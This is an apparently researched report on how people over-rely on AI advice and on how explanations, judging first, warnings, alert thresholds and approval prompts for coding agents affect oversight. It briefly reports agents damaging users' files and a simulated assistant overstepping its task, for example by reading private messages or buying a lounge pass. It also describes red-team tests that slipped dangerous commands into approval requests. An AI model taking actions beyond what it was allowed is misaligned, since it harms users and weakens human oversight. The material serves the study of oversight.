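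Written explanations may have had the opposite effect on the visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities. The differences among the displays narrowly missed statistical significance, and different AI models supplied the answers, so the comparison is rough. But the effect is plausible, because it is harder to check a paragraph about shapes against a picture than an argument against a text.

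### Making checking cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money people could earn by being right.

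A simplified calculation shows why the cost matters. Suppose a reviewer thinks that the AI is wrong with probability *q* and that passing on an error would cost her an amount *L*. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making only when:

cost of checking < *q* × *L*

With *q* at 10% and *L* at £1, a check is worth at most 10p of her time. If the AI improves and *q* falls to 2%, a check is worth at most 2p. The better the AI becomes, the quicker a check has to be for people to bother with it. People have no reason to examine an explanation if doing so takes as long as solving the problem from scratch.

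*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI states that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take extremely long but checking one is quick.

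They calculate what a perfect check would be worth. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person working alone is right in a share *h*, she can accept every right answer and solve the rest herself:

accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

If a person is right 80% of the time, even an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises accuracy to 82%. If the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 75%, accuracy rises to 90%. These figures are optimistic, because the cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. But they show why checkable explanations can be valuable even when the AI is worse than the person.

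Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They did so in only three of the other 24, including two from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three the recommendation and confidence figure worked as well without the explanation. This pattern supports Fok and Weld's theory but is not an independent test of it, because they decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known.

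Their argument also explains why the same kind of explanation can work in one task and fail in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects can't confirm that a review is positive, because the rest of the review may be scathing. The AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead a reader who notices the flaw to reject that answer.

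An explanation does not have to describe how the AI reached its answer. Many researchers have tried to make explanations faithful in this sense, which helps developers look for faults in a model. But Fok and Weld argue that, for someone deciding a single case, a route through the maze is just as good if the AI drew it after guessing the answer. A complete and accurate list of the model's numerical weights would be faithful but useless to that person.

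Some evidence suggests that people can also use flaws within an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies in an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. This fits the designers' hope, and readers can spot a contradiction without outside knowledge. But an explanation can be consistent and still wrong, like the one that dates the opening of the Forth Bridge to 1882.

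Even when explanations don't let people fully check a recommendation, they may sometimes help by telling people something they did not know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations improved people's decisions in one of them, which was about whether a text was deceptive. Few people know the signs of a fake review. In the other experiment, people judged whether texts were positive or negative. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations contained little useful information that they lacked.

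### A test for designers

Readers should be able to check an explanation without trusting the AI. They should be able to confirm each stated reason from the case itself or from a source they have independent grounds to believe. The reasons, if true, should also be enough to establish the answer, and checking them should take less time than working out the answer alone.

| Explanation | Can the reader check the answer with it? |
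|---|---|
| A route drawn through a maze | Yes, if it reaches the exit. A blocked route doesn't prove that no other exists. |
| "An article gives the year 1882" | No, unless the article is one click away and the reader opens it. |
| A linked passage stating that the bridge opened in 1890 | Yes, if she trusts the source. |
| Highlighted words in a review | No, because she still has to read the rest. |
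| "Photographs: reasonable. Specifications: reasonable." | No, because these are two more verdicts to trust. |
| "The price is fair for this mileage" | Only partly. She can see the mileage, but needs the prices of similar cars. |
| "All tests pass", beside a change to a program | No, but she could check by running the tests herself, if they cover the change. |

The explanation also has to match the question. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the AI recommends the nearest one. Drawing the route to that exit shows that it is reachable but not that it is nearest. To check that, the reader would need the shortest routes to all three. Similarly, a reason why one used car is a good buy does little to show that it is the best of three.

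For some decisions, no explanation can let people verify the AI's advice. A judge cannot use the case file to verify a prediction about whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome is still uncertain. At most, an explanation can show an obvious fault, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else.

A designer can try the test on a few dozen past recommendations, including some that were wrong. People who do not know which are wrong should judge them with and without the explanation, while the designer records how long they take. The comparison group should still see the recommendations, because a comparison with unaided people would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the advice. If the catch rate rises and the false override rate does not, the explanation is helping people check. If both rates fall, it is mainly persuading people to accept the advice.

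If an explanation doesn't help, the designer can often replace the AI's reasoning with the information it is based on, such as the linked passage or the prices of similar cars. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first having some people do the task without explanations, to find out what information they lack. If an explanation doesn't provide any of that information, developers can keep it in their logs instead of showing it to users, and it may still help them find faults in the model.

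## Asking people to judge first, or warning them of errors

A designer can change when people see a display without changing its content. In the Forth Bridge example, a rater who first reads "Accurate, because an article gives the year 1882" will probably look for 1882 in the sources, and she will find it. A rater who has seen only the sentence is more likely to look up when the bridge opened. If she writes down "Inaccurate" before she sees the assistant's verdict, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again.

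### What people see first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether product ratings depend on the order in which people read customer reviews and Amazon's AI summaries of them. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone read the product description first, then either the AI summary followed by the reviews or the reviews followed by the summary. The summary and the reviews could each be favourable or unfavourable, and people rated the product again after reading each.

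Order had the largest effect in the experiment. The summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about as much influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so users' own reports of what swayed them are not reliable. The experiment measured influence, not whether people caught errors, because opinions about a dog leash have no right answer. The results are still a reason to put quotations above an AI summary.

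People who have given their own answer first are less likely to change it, whether or not the advice is right. Cohen and colleagues analyzed 206 answers to their visual puzzles where a student first disagreed with the AI. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that the student adopted the AI's answer fell by 42%, after allowing for whether the student and the AI were right. A student with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 37% chance at 4 and 25% at 5. Judging first can therefore protect people from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice.

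### Forcing a decision or a delay

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces meant to make people think before accepting advice. They call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis has the same purpose. They had 199 online workers look at pictures of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour.

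One group had no help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three groups could get the same suggestions and explanation, but not straight away:

- One group had to click a button to see them.
- Another had to make a decision first and could then change it.
- The third waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

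The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two ordinary displays, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases they would have judged better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than those who don't, so some reviewers may gain little even when the average result is good.

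Making people click or wait for advice might reduce over-reliance just by making them less willing to take any advice. That would backfire if most overrides were mistakes, as they were in the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Tests of a forced delay should therefore also measure the false override rate.

### Practising without the AI

A simpler approach is to let people do the task alone for a while before using the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with images of invented tissue samples containing dark and light cells. Participants had to say whether each sample showed a disease, and the answer depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. These errors were easy to see, since people working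 alone misjudged only about 6% of such samples.

In one of the experiments, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. The table shows how often they were wrong about the samples that the AI always mislabelled.

| Group | First 40 samples | Second 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who first worked alone, and showed that they could do the task, then followed 37% of the AI's wrong labels, the same share as people who had the AI from the start. About 81% of the participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

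Order did affect how people performed without the AI. Those who started with it kept making its errors after it was turned off. In an earlier experiment with 199 people, users' error rate fell from 35% to 18% when the AI was turned off, but people who had never used it were wrong only 5% of the time. Former users also showed the same bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. They labelled an average of 2.9 out of five in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used it.

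A practice session therefore can't replace asking people to answer each case before they see the AI's advice. In these experiments, the AI's label appeared with the sample, so nobody had to commit to an answer before seeing the label. The lasting bias is also a problem for designs that do ask for a first answer, because a reviewer who has worked with a biased system for months may repeat its mistake in her first answer, before she sees its advice.

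### The hybrid confirmation tree

People who judge first often stick to their answer when the AI is right. The hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues compared with ordinary AI advice, avoids this problem because nobody has to change their mind:

1. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case separately.
3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
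4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that judgement is final.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *a*, each person is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. Then:

accuracy = *a* × [*h* + (1 − *h*) × *h*] + (1 − *a*) × *h*²

If the AI is right, the tree gives the right answer when at least one of the two people is right, but if the AI is wrong, both people must be right. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, the tree gives the right answer in 94% of the cases the AI gets right and 56% of those it gets wrong, or 88% overall. That is more accurate than either the AI or a person working alone, but the tree catches fewer of the AI's errors than a person working alone, who would be right in 75% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

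Berger and colleagues applied the tree to their ten datasets by combining answers that people had given without AI help. The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points when they pooled the data. Most of the advantage came from disagreements in which the AI was right. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of these, while people who received the AI's advice adopted it in 34%.

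When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than people who had advice and 17 points worse than people working alone. Shared errors make this weakness worse than the formula suggests. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the tree accepts the wrong answer without a second person reviewing it. Even when the first person is right, the case may be hard enough to mislead the second.

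Whether the tree is worth using therefore depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false override. Compared with ordinary advice, the tree gained 10.4 points on the 77% of cases where the AI was right and lost 11.9 points on the other 23%. On these figures, ordinary advice is better once a missed error is about three times as bad as a false override.

The tree also works poorly when people are close to guessing. On the fake hotel reviews, where the AI far outperformed people, those using the tree did better than those given plain advice but six points worse than those who saw the AI's answer with a statement of how accurate the AI was. This is probably because accepting nearly all of the AI's answers was a good policy. Compared with 16 versions of the advice that added explanations or accuracy information, the tree did better than 11, about as well as two and worse than three, all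 three on the hotel reviews.

The tree's accuracy also depends on the second person's skill. When someone from the weakest third of participants judged first, the tree was 17 points more accurate than giving that person AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the strongest third, but one point less accurate if the tiebreaker also came from the weakest third. A hospital could have trainees judge every case and senior doctors settle the disagreements. But those doctors would know that each case had caused a disagreement, and recombined answers from old experiments can't show how that would affect them.

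### Warnings about mistakes

Warning people of errors takes very little effort compared with asking them to judge first. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same kind of tissue samples to test whether warnings make people less likely to follow an AI's errors. In the first of three experiments, some people read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and others nothing about errors. The next two experiments used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased or wrong. The table shows people's approximate error rates on the samples that the AI mislabelled.

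| Experiment | What people read | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people) | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third (243 people) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

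In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" followed fewer wrong labels than people who read nothing about errors, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the session. They rejected hardly any more of the correct labels, so they did not simply become more suspicious of every label. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether stating the risk of error works better than stating the equivalent accuracy.

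The general warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while people were using the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. This is weak evidence of protection, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

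Peters and Scharlau found no benefit from a stronger instruction in their image-sorting experiment. They told some participants that some of the AI's errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and advised them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants rejected 55.8% of the wrong advice and 14.9% of the right advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% for the other participants. Measured by d′, right advice helped them slightly less, and wrong advice harmed them about as much. The instruction helped in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

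*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to systems such as an airline's customer-service chatbot. A hallucination is a plausible answer that is not true to its source. Of the measures reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed diagnostic advice. Such a notice may also give a company little legal protection. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

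### Why a warning might fail

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between whether a warning makes people sceptical, whether it leads them to check the answer, and whether it makes them rely on it less. Most studies measure only reliance, so they cannot show where a warning failed. In one experiment in the review, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

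Not knowing the AI's error rate does not seem to be the main reason people fail to catch bad recommendations. In the first tissue experiment, the people who had read nothing about errors estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they followed more wrong labels than any other group. In the third, about 81% of the unwarned group and 85% of the warned group noticed errors, so most people would have found out about the errors without the warning.

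What the control group reads also matters. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the control group had read that some errors might occur, so the experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one. The control groups in the tissue experiments had read nothing about errors. Perhaps the first mention of errors has some effect and a stronger warning adds little.

People who suspect the advice is wrong must also be able to check it. In the tissue task, they only had to look at the colours. In the image-sorting task, the average unaided d′ was 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct for someone with no bias toward either answer, so many people could not have confirmed a suspicion by looking harder. The difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the general warning also failed in one of the two experiments where checking was easy.

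The most promising warnings describe where the AI fails. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A rater using the fact-checking assistant would know what to check after reading "It sometimes confuses the start of construction with the opening", while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence. A company can write such a warning only about weaknesses it has found, and it might make people less careful about other kinds of error.

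Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning may work better if it stays on the screen, but the evidence is mixed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three measures on 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some people became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

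### The cost of judging first

Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's advice takes about as long as deciding without it, so the advice can improve the decision but can't save that time. A 30-second wait per case adds 100 minutes to a day with 200 cases. The hybrid confirmation tree needed 1.20 to 1.49 human judgements per case in the ten datasets, or 200 to 490 extra judgements per 1,000 cases. That is still far fewer than the 1,000 extra needed for two people to judge every case.

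Sometimes people don't have time to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. A pilot whose aircraft is about to stall can't record a diagnosis before looking at the display. In other jobs, such as monitoring gauges, people use the AI because they can't watch everything, and there may be no case to judge until the AI raises an alert. Answering first is also of little use when the person can't do the task alone.

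Open-ended work poses a different problem. A programmer who has to write the code before seeing the AI's version gains little from having the AI, and the tree works only when answers are simple enough for "agree" and "disagree" to have a clear meaning. A partial version may still be possible. Before opening an AI summary of a patient's record, a nurse could look up the current dose and write it down, so that a wrong dose in the summary would conflict with her note.

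If it is too expensive to have reviewers answer every case before they see the AI's advice, a company could require this for a random sample and for the kinds of cases in which its AI fails most often. The company could also use the random sample to measure how well reviewers still do without advice, and to check whether they have begun to make the AI's mistakes on their own.

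## Deciding how often to alert or ask for approval

A company that can't have people judge every case has to choose which cases to show them. Its system can raise an alert when something looks wrong, or stop and ask for approval before it acts. Each interruption gives people a chance to catch an error, but it also uses up their attention, and most interruptions turn out to be needless. As warnings or approval requests pile up, people pay less attention to them, which is called alert fatigue.

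### Most alerts about rare errors are false

Suppose 1% of cases are bad, and a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of good cases that it leaves alone. Out of 1,000 cases, 10 are bad, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags 10% of the 990 good cases, or 99. So only 9 of its 108 alerts, about 8%, are real. This share is the precision of the alerts:

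precision = (*b* × *s*) / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Here *b* is the share of cases that are bad, *s* is the sensitivity, and *f* is the false alarm rate, or 1 minus the specificity. In this example, the odds that a case is bad are 1 to 99 before the alert. The alert multiplies them by *s*/*f*, which is 9, so they become 1 to 11. For half of the alerts to be real, *s*/*f* would have to be 99, so a detector that flagged 90% of the bad cases could flag only about 0.9% of the good ones.

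Designers can raise precision by making the detector's threshold stricter, but the detector then misses more bad cases. The next table assumes 10,000 cases, 100 of them bad, and a detector with the same d′ as the one above (about 2.6).

| Sensitivity | Bad cases missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 4,020 | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| 70% | 30 | 205 | 25% |
| 50% | 50 | 51 | 50% |

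Going from 90% to 99% catches nine more bad cases but adds about 3,000 false alerts, or about 340 for each extra catch. If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alert, 90% is the best of these four settings, but if it is only ten times as bad, 70% is better.

That calculation assumes people respond to every alert. Suppose instead they act on 20% of the real alerts when precision is 8%, and on 60% when it is 25%. People then catch 18 problems with the more sensitive setting (90 × 0.2) and 42 with the less sensitive one (70 × 0.6). These response rates are invented, but they show why a detector that misses more can still protect people better. A designer needs to know how people respond at each setting, which the detector's test results don't measure.

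### Ignoring an alert and trusting silence

People can respond to a detector in two separate ways. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means assuming that all is well when there is no alert. The detector above is right in 8% of the cases where it gives an alert and in 891 of the 892 where it doesn't. Someone who dismisses most of its alerts and never checks the cases without one may be responding sensibly to both.

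In experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), false alarms lowered both compliance (acting on alerts) and reliance (trusting the detector when it is silent), while misses lowered only reliance. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. Because false alarms can also lower reliance, too many of them can lead people to spend time checking cases that the detector has correctly passed.

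Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies and found that people did worse with an imperfect aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and notes that people may keep relying on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

Neither figure is a suitable standard for alerts about rare errors. An aid that catches 75% of bad cases and passes 75% of good ones is 75% reliable however many cases are bad. If half the cases are bad, 75% of its alerts are correct, but if 1% are bad, only 3% are. At that 1% rate, an aid that never raises an alert is right 99% of the time.

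### What doctors do with drug alerts

Hospitals have the longest record of alerts that people mostly dismiss. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the software shows a warning that the doctor can usually override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of the alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

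To tell whether a high override rate means missed danger, someone has to judge which overrides were wrong. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected studies in which pharmacists or doctors had done this, usually by comparing the patient's chart with published guidelines. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The override rate alone can be misleading, as in two of these studies, Wong and colleagues' on dose alerts in intensive care and Cho and colleagues' on dose alerts for outpatients with poor kidney function.

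| Study | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10% |
| Cho and colleagues | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% |

The doctors with the lower override rate wrongly dismissed about five times as many alerts, so a hospital that looked only at the override rate would have tried to fix the wrong system.

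*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported which alert overrides were appropriate. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Even a careful judgement of overrides leaves out dangers that triggered no alert.

It is also unclear how much these alerts help when doctors accept them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is consistent with either a useful benefit or some harm. A five-year study in five Australian hospitals, described in Australian Pharmacist's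 *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, found that switching on the alerts reduced neither important interactions nor harm to patients.

### Habituation or a sensible choice

People may stop responding to alerts for two reasons. One explanation is habituation, in which a repeated signal stops attracting attention, whatever it means, and a doctor dismisses the warning before taking in the words. The other is that she has learned that such warnings are nearly always needless and has reasonably decided that they aren't worth reading. The remedy depends on the cause. A new colour or position might help a habituated doctor, but it would soon stop working on one who knows that 92% of the alerts are false.

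Ray and colleagues suggest comparing different types of alert. If people override all types about equally often, including the important ones, fatigue is the more likely cause. If they wrongly override one type but respond well to others, they have probably misjudged that type, perhaps because the alert doesn't make the danger clear. Showing fewer alerts would then help little and might remove some that matter.

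By that test, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* appears to show alert fatigue. Doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those for life-threatening reactions. But the test isn't conclusive, because many patients tolerate a drug that their record lists as an allergy. If that is as common for severe reactions as for mild ones, doctors could reasonably override both kinds of alert at the same rate.

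By contrast, doctors' acceptance of a much narrower alert held steady for years. The alert warned doctors who prescribed certain anti-inflammatory drugs to patients whose genes make them slow to break those drugs down. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 such alerts (63%), and that the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted the alert more often for patients with the more serious form of the problem (70% compared with 61%). So people don't always become less responsive to an alert after years of exposure. But this alert was both more relevant and far rarer than the allergy alerts, and the figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

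Ray and colleagues propose that a company monitoring its own system treat fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but one advantage is that it requires someone to decide which responses were appropriate.

### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a person's computer. Many ask for approval before running a command, so the user reviews dozens or hundreds of small recommendations a day. The most detailed figures on how people respond come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic was therefore arguing that people are poor at reviewing these requests.

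Users approved 97% of the individual requests. This figure has the same weakness as a doctor's override rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

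The fall fits both explanations of fatigue, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has also learned that danger is rare. But fatigue can explain only part of the result, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have worried because none of their own code was at risk in the test environment. People might be more careful with their own files, although the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

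The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it let through, so having them review what it allowed would have added very little. But the comparison leaves out false alarms, and the testers were paying little attention. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Both articles still recommend human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

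The earlier article also shows the threshold trade-off in a real product. A fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage to re-examine the flagged commands cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first filter's alerts would be for dangerous commands, compared with about 17% of alerts from the two-stage system. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

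### Careful people who click through

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so developers probably review requests less carefully than they reported.

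Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. This matters because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without a close look.

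Frequent requests can also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips them altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had approved everything in advance.

In 31 reports, the request showed the command without explaining its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. People would still be unable to judge these requests if they received fewer of them. A better request would list the files that the command will change or delete and state whether the user can undo the changes.

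### Asking less often

If fatigue is the main problem, people should do better when a system asks only about doubtful cases. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

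One group had to approve every action. A second group had to decide on only ten, because a language model had already allowed eight harmless ones. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decides what to ask | Requests per person | Share of requests that were overreach | Overreach blocked |
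|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every action needs approval) | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| A language model | 10 | 70% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 40% |

Removing nearly half of the requests almost doubled their precision, but people didn't block more of the overreach. The share they blocked fell from 60% to 54%, a small drop that could easily be chance. An 11-minute session may be too short for fatigue to set in, so fewer requests could still help over weeks of use, and they save time immediately. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that people automatically give the attention they save to the remaining requests.

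The standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules instead of deciding in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan could not determine why this group approved more. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, because nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although the task hadn't included that call. All three groups reported feeling in control.

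Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. A system that learned from a user who clicked through 50 requests without reading them would turn her inattention into a permanent permission. Yan's proposal is safer if the user must confirm each new rule separately and the system learns only from approvals of requests she demonstrably read.

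### Sorting requests by what could go wrong

A less drastic remedy is to tier the alerts, so that the system interrupts people for the most serious cases, shows milder ones in the margin and only logs the rest. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted medication alerts are associated with fewer errors and less harm from drugs. The review assessed several kinds of improvement together, so it doesn't show how much the tiers contribute. Poly and colleagues suggest first revising the alerts that doctors most often override for good reason, such as those about duplicate drugs and allergies.

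Agents can use similar tiers. Anthropic lets its agent read files freely and edit files inside the project, where the user can reverse changes, and checks most other actions before they run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they already look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

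Actions can be sorted into the wrong tier. Yan tested a language model that assigns software tools to categories by their likely consequences. When Yan simulated a ban on a category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that were needlessly interrupted or blocked from 4% to 7%. A company should therefore base its tiers on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it, and use the higher tier when it is unsure where an action belongs.

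### Reviewing a plan or a batch

Another way to interrupt less is to ask about several steps at once. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of single requests. People may think harder about plans, but they may also have more reasons to reject them. A plan appears before the work begins, usually in ordinary language, and a user may reject it because she would prefer another approach. By the time she sees a command during the work, she has already accepted the general direction. The 39% includes disagreements of every kind, and Anthropic did not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans people approved.

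A plan also leaves out detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the exact instruction that carries out one of its steps. "Remove old log files" may be a good plan even if the command names the wrong folder. In Magentic-UI, the interface examined in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), the user can edit the plan at the start, and the agent asks for approval again before any irreversible action.

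Checkpoints in the middle of a task group the steps that have already run. A simplified calculation shows how far apart to place them. Suppose each check takes *c* seconds, each step takes *t* seconds to redo, and each step goes wrong with a small probability *p*. With a check every *n* steps, an error wastes about half of the steps between checks, so the average cost per step is:

*c*/*n* + *p* × *t* × *n*/2

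This is lowest when *n* = √[2*c* / (*p* × *t*)]. If a check takes 30 seconds, a step takes 10 seconds, and 5% of steps go wrong, the best interval is about 11 steps. Checks should be closer together when errors are common and further apart when checking is slow.

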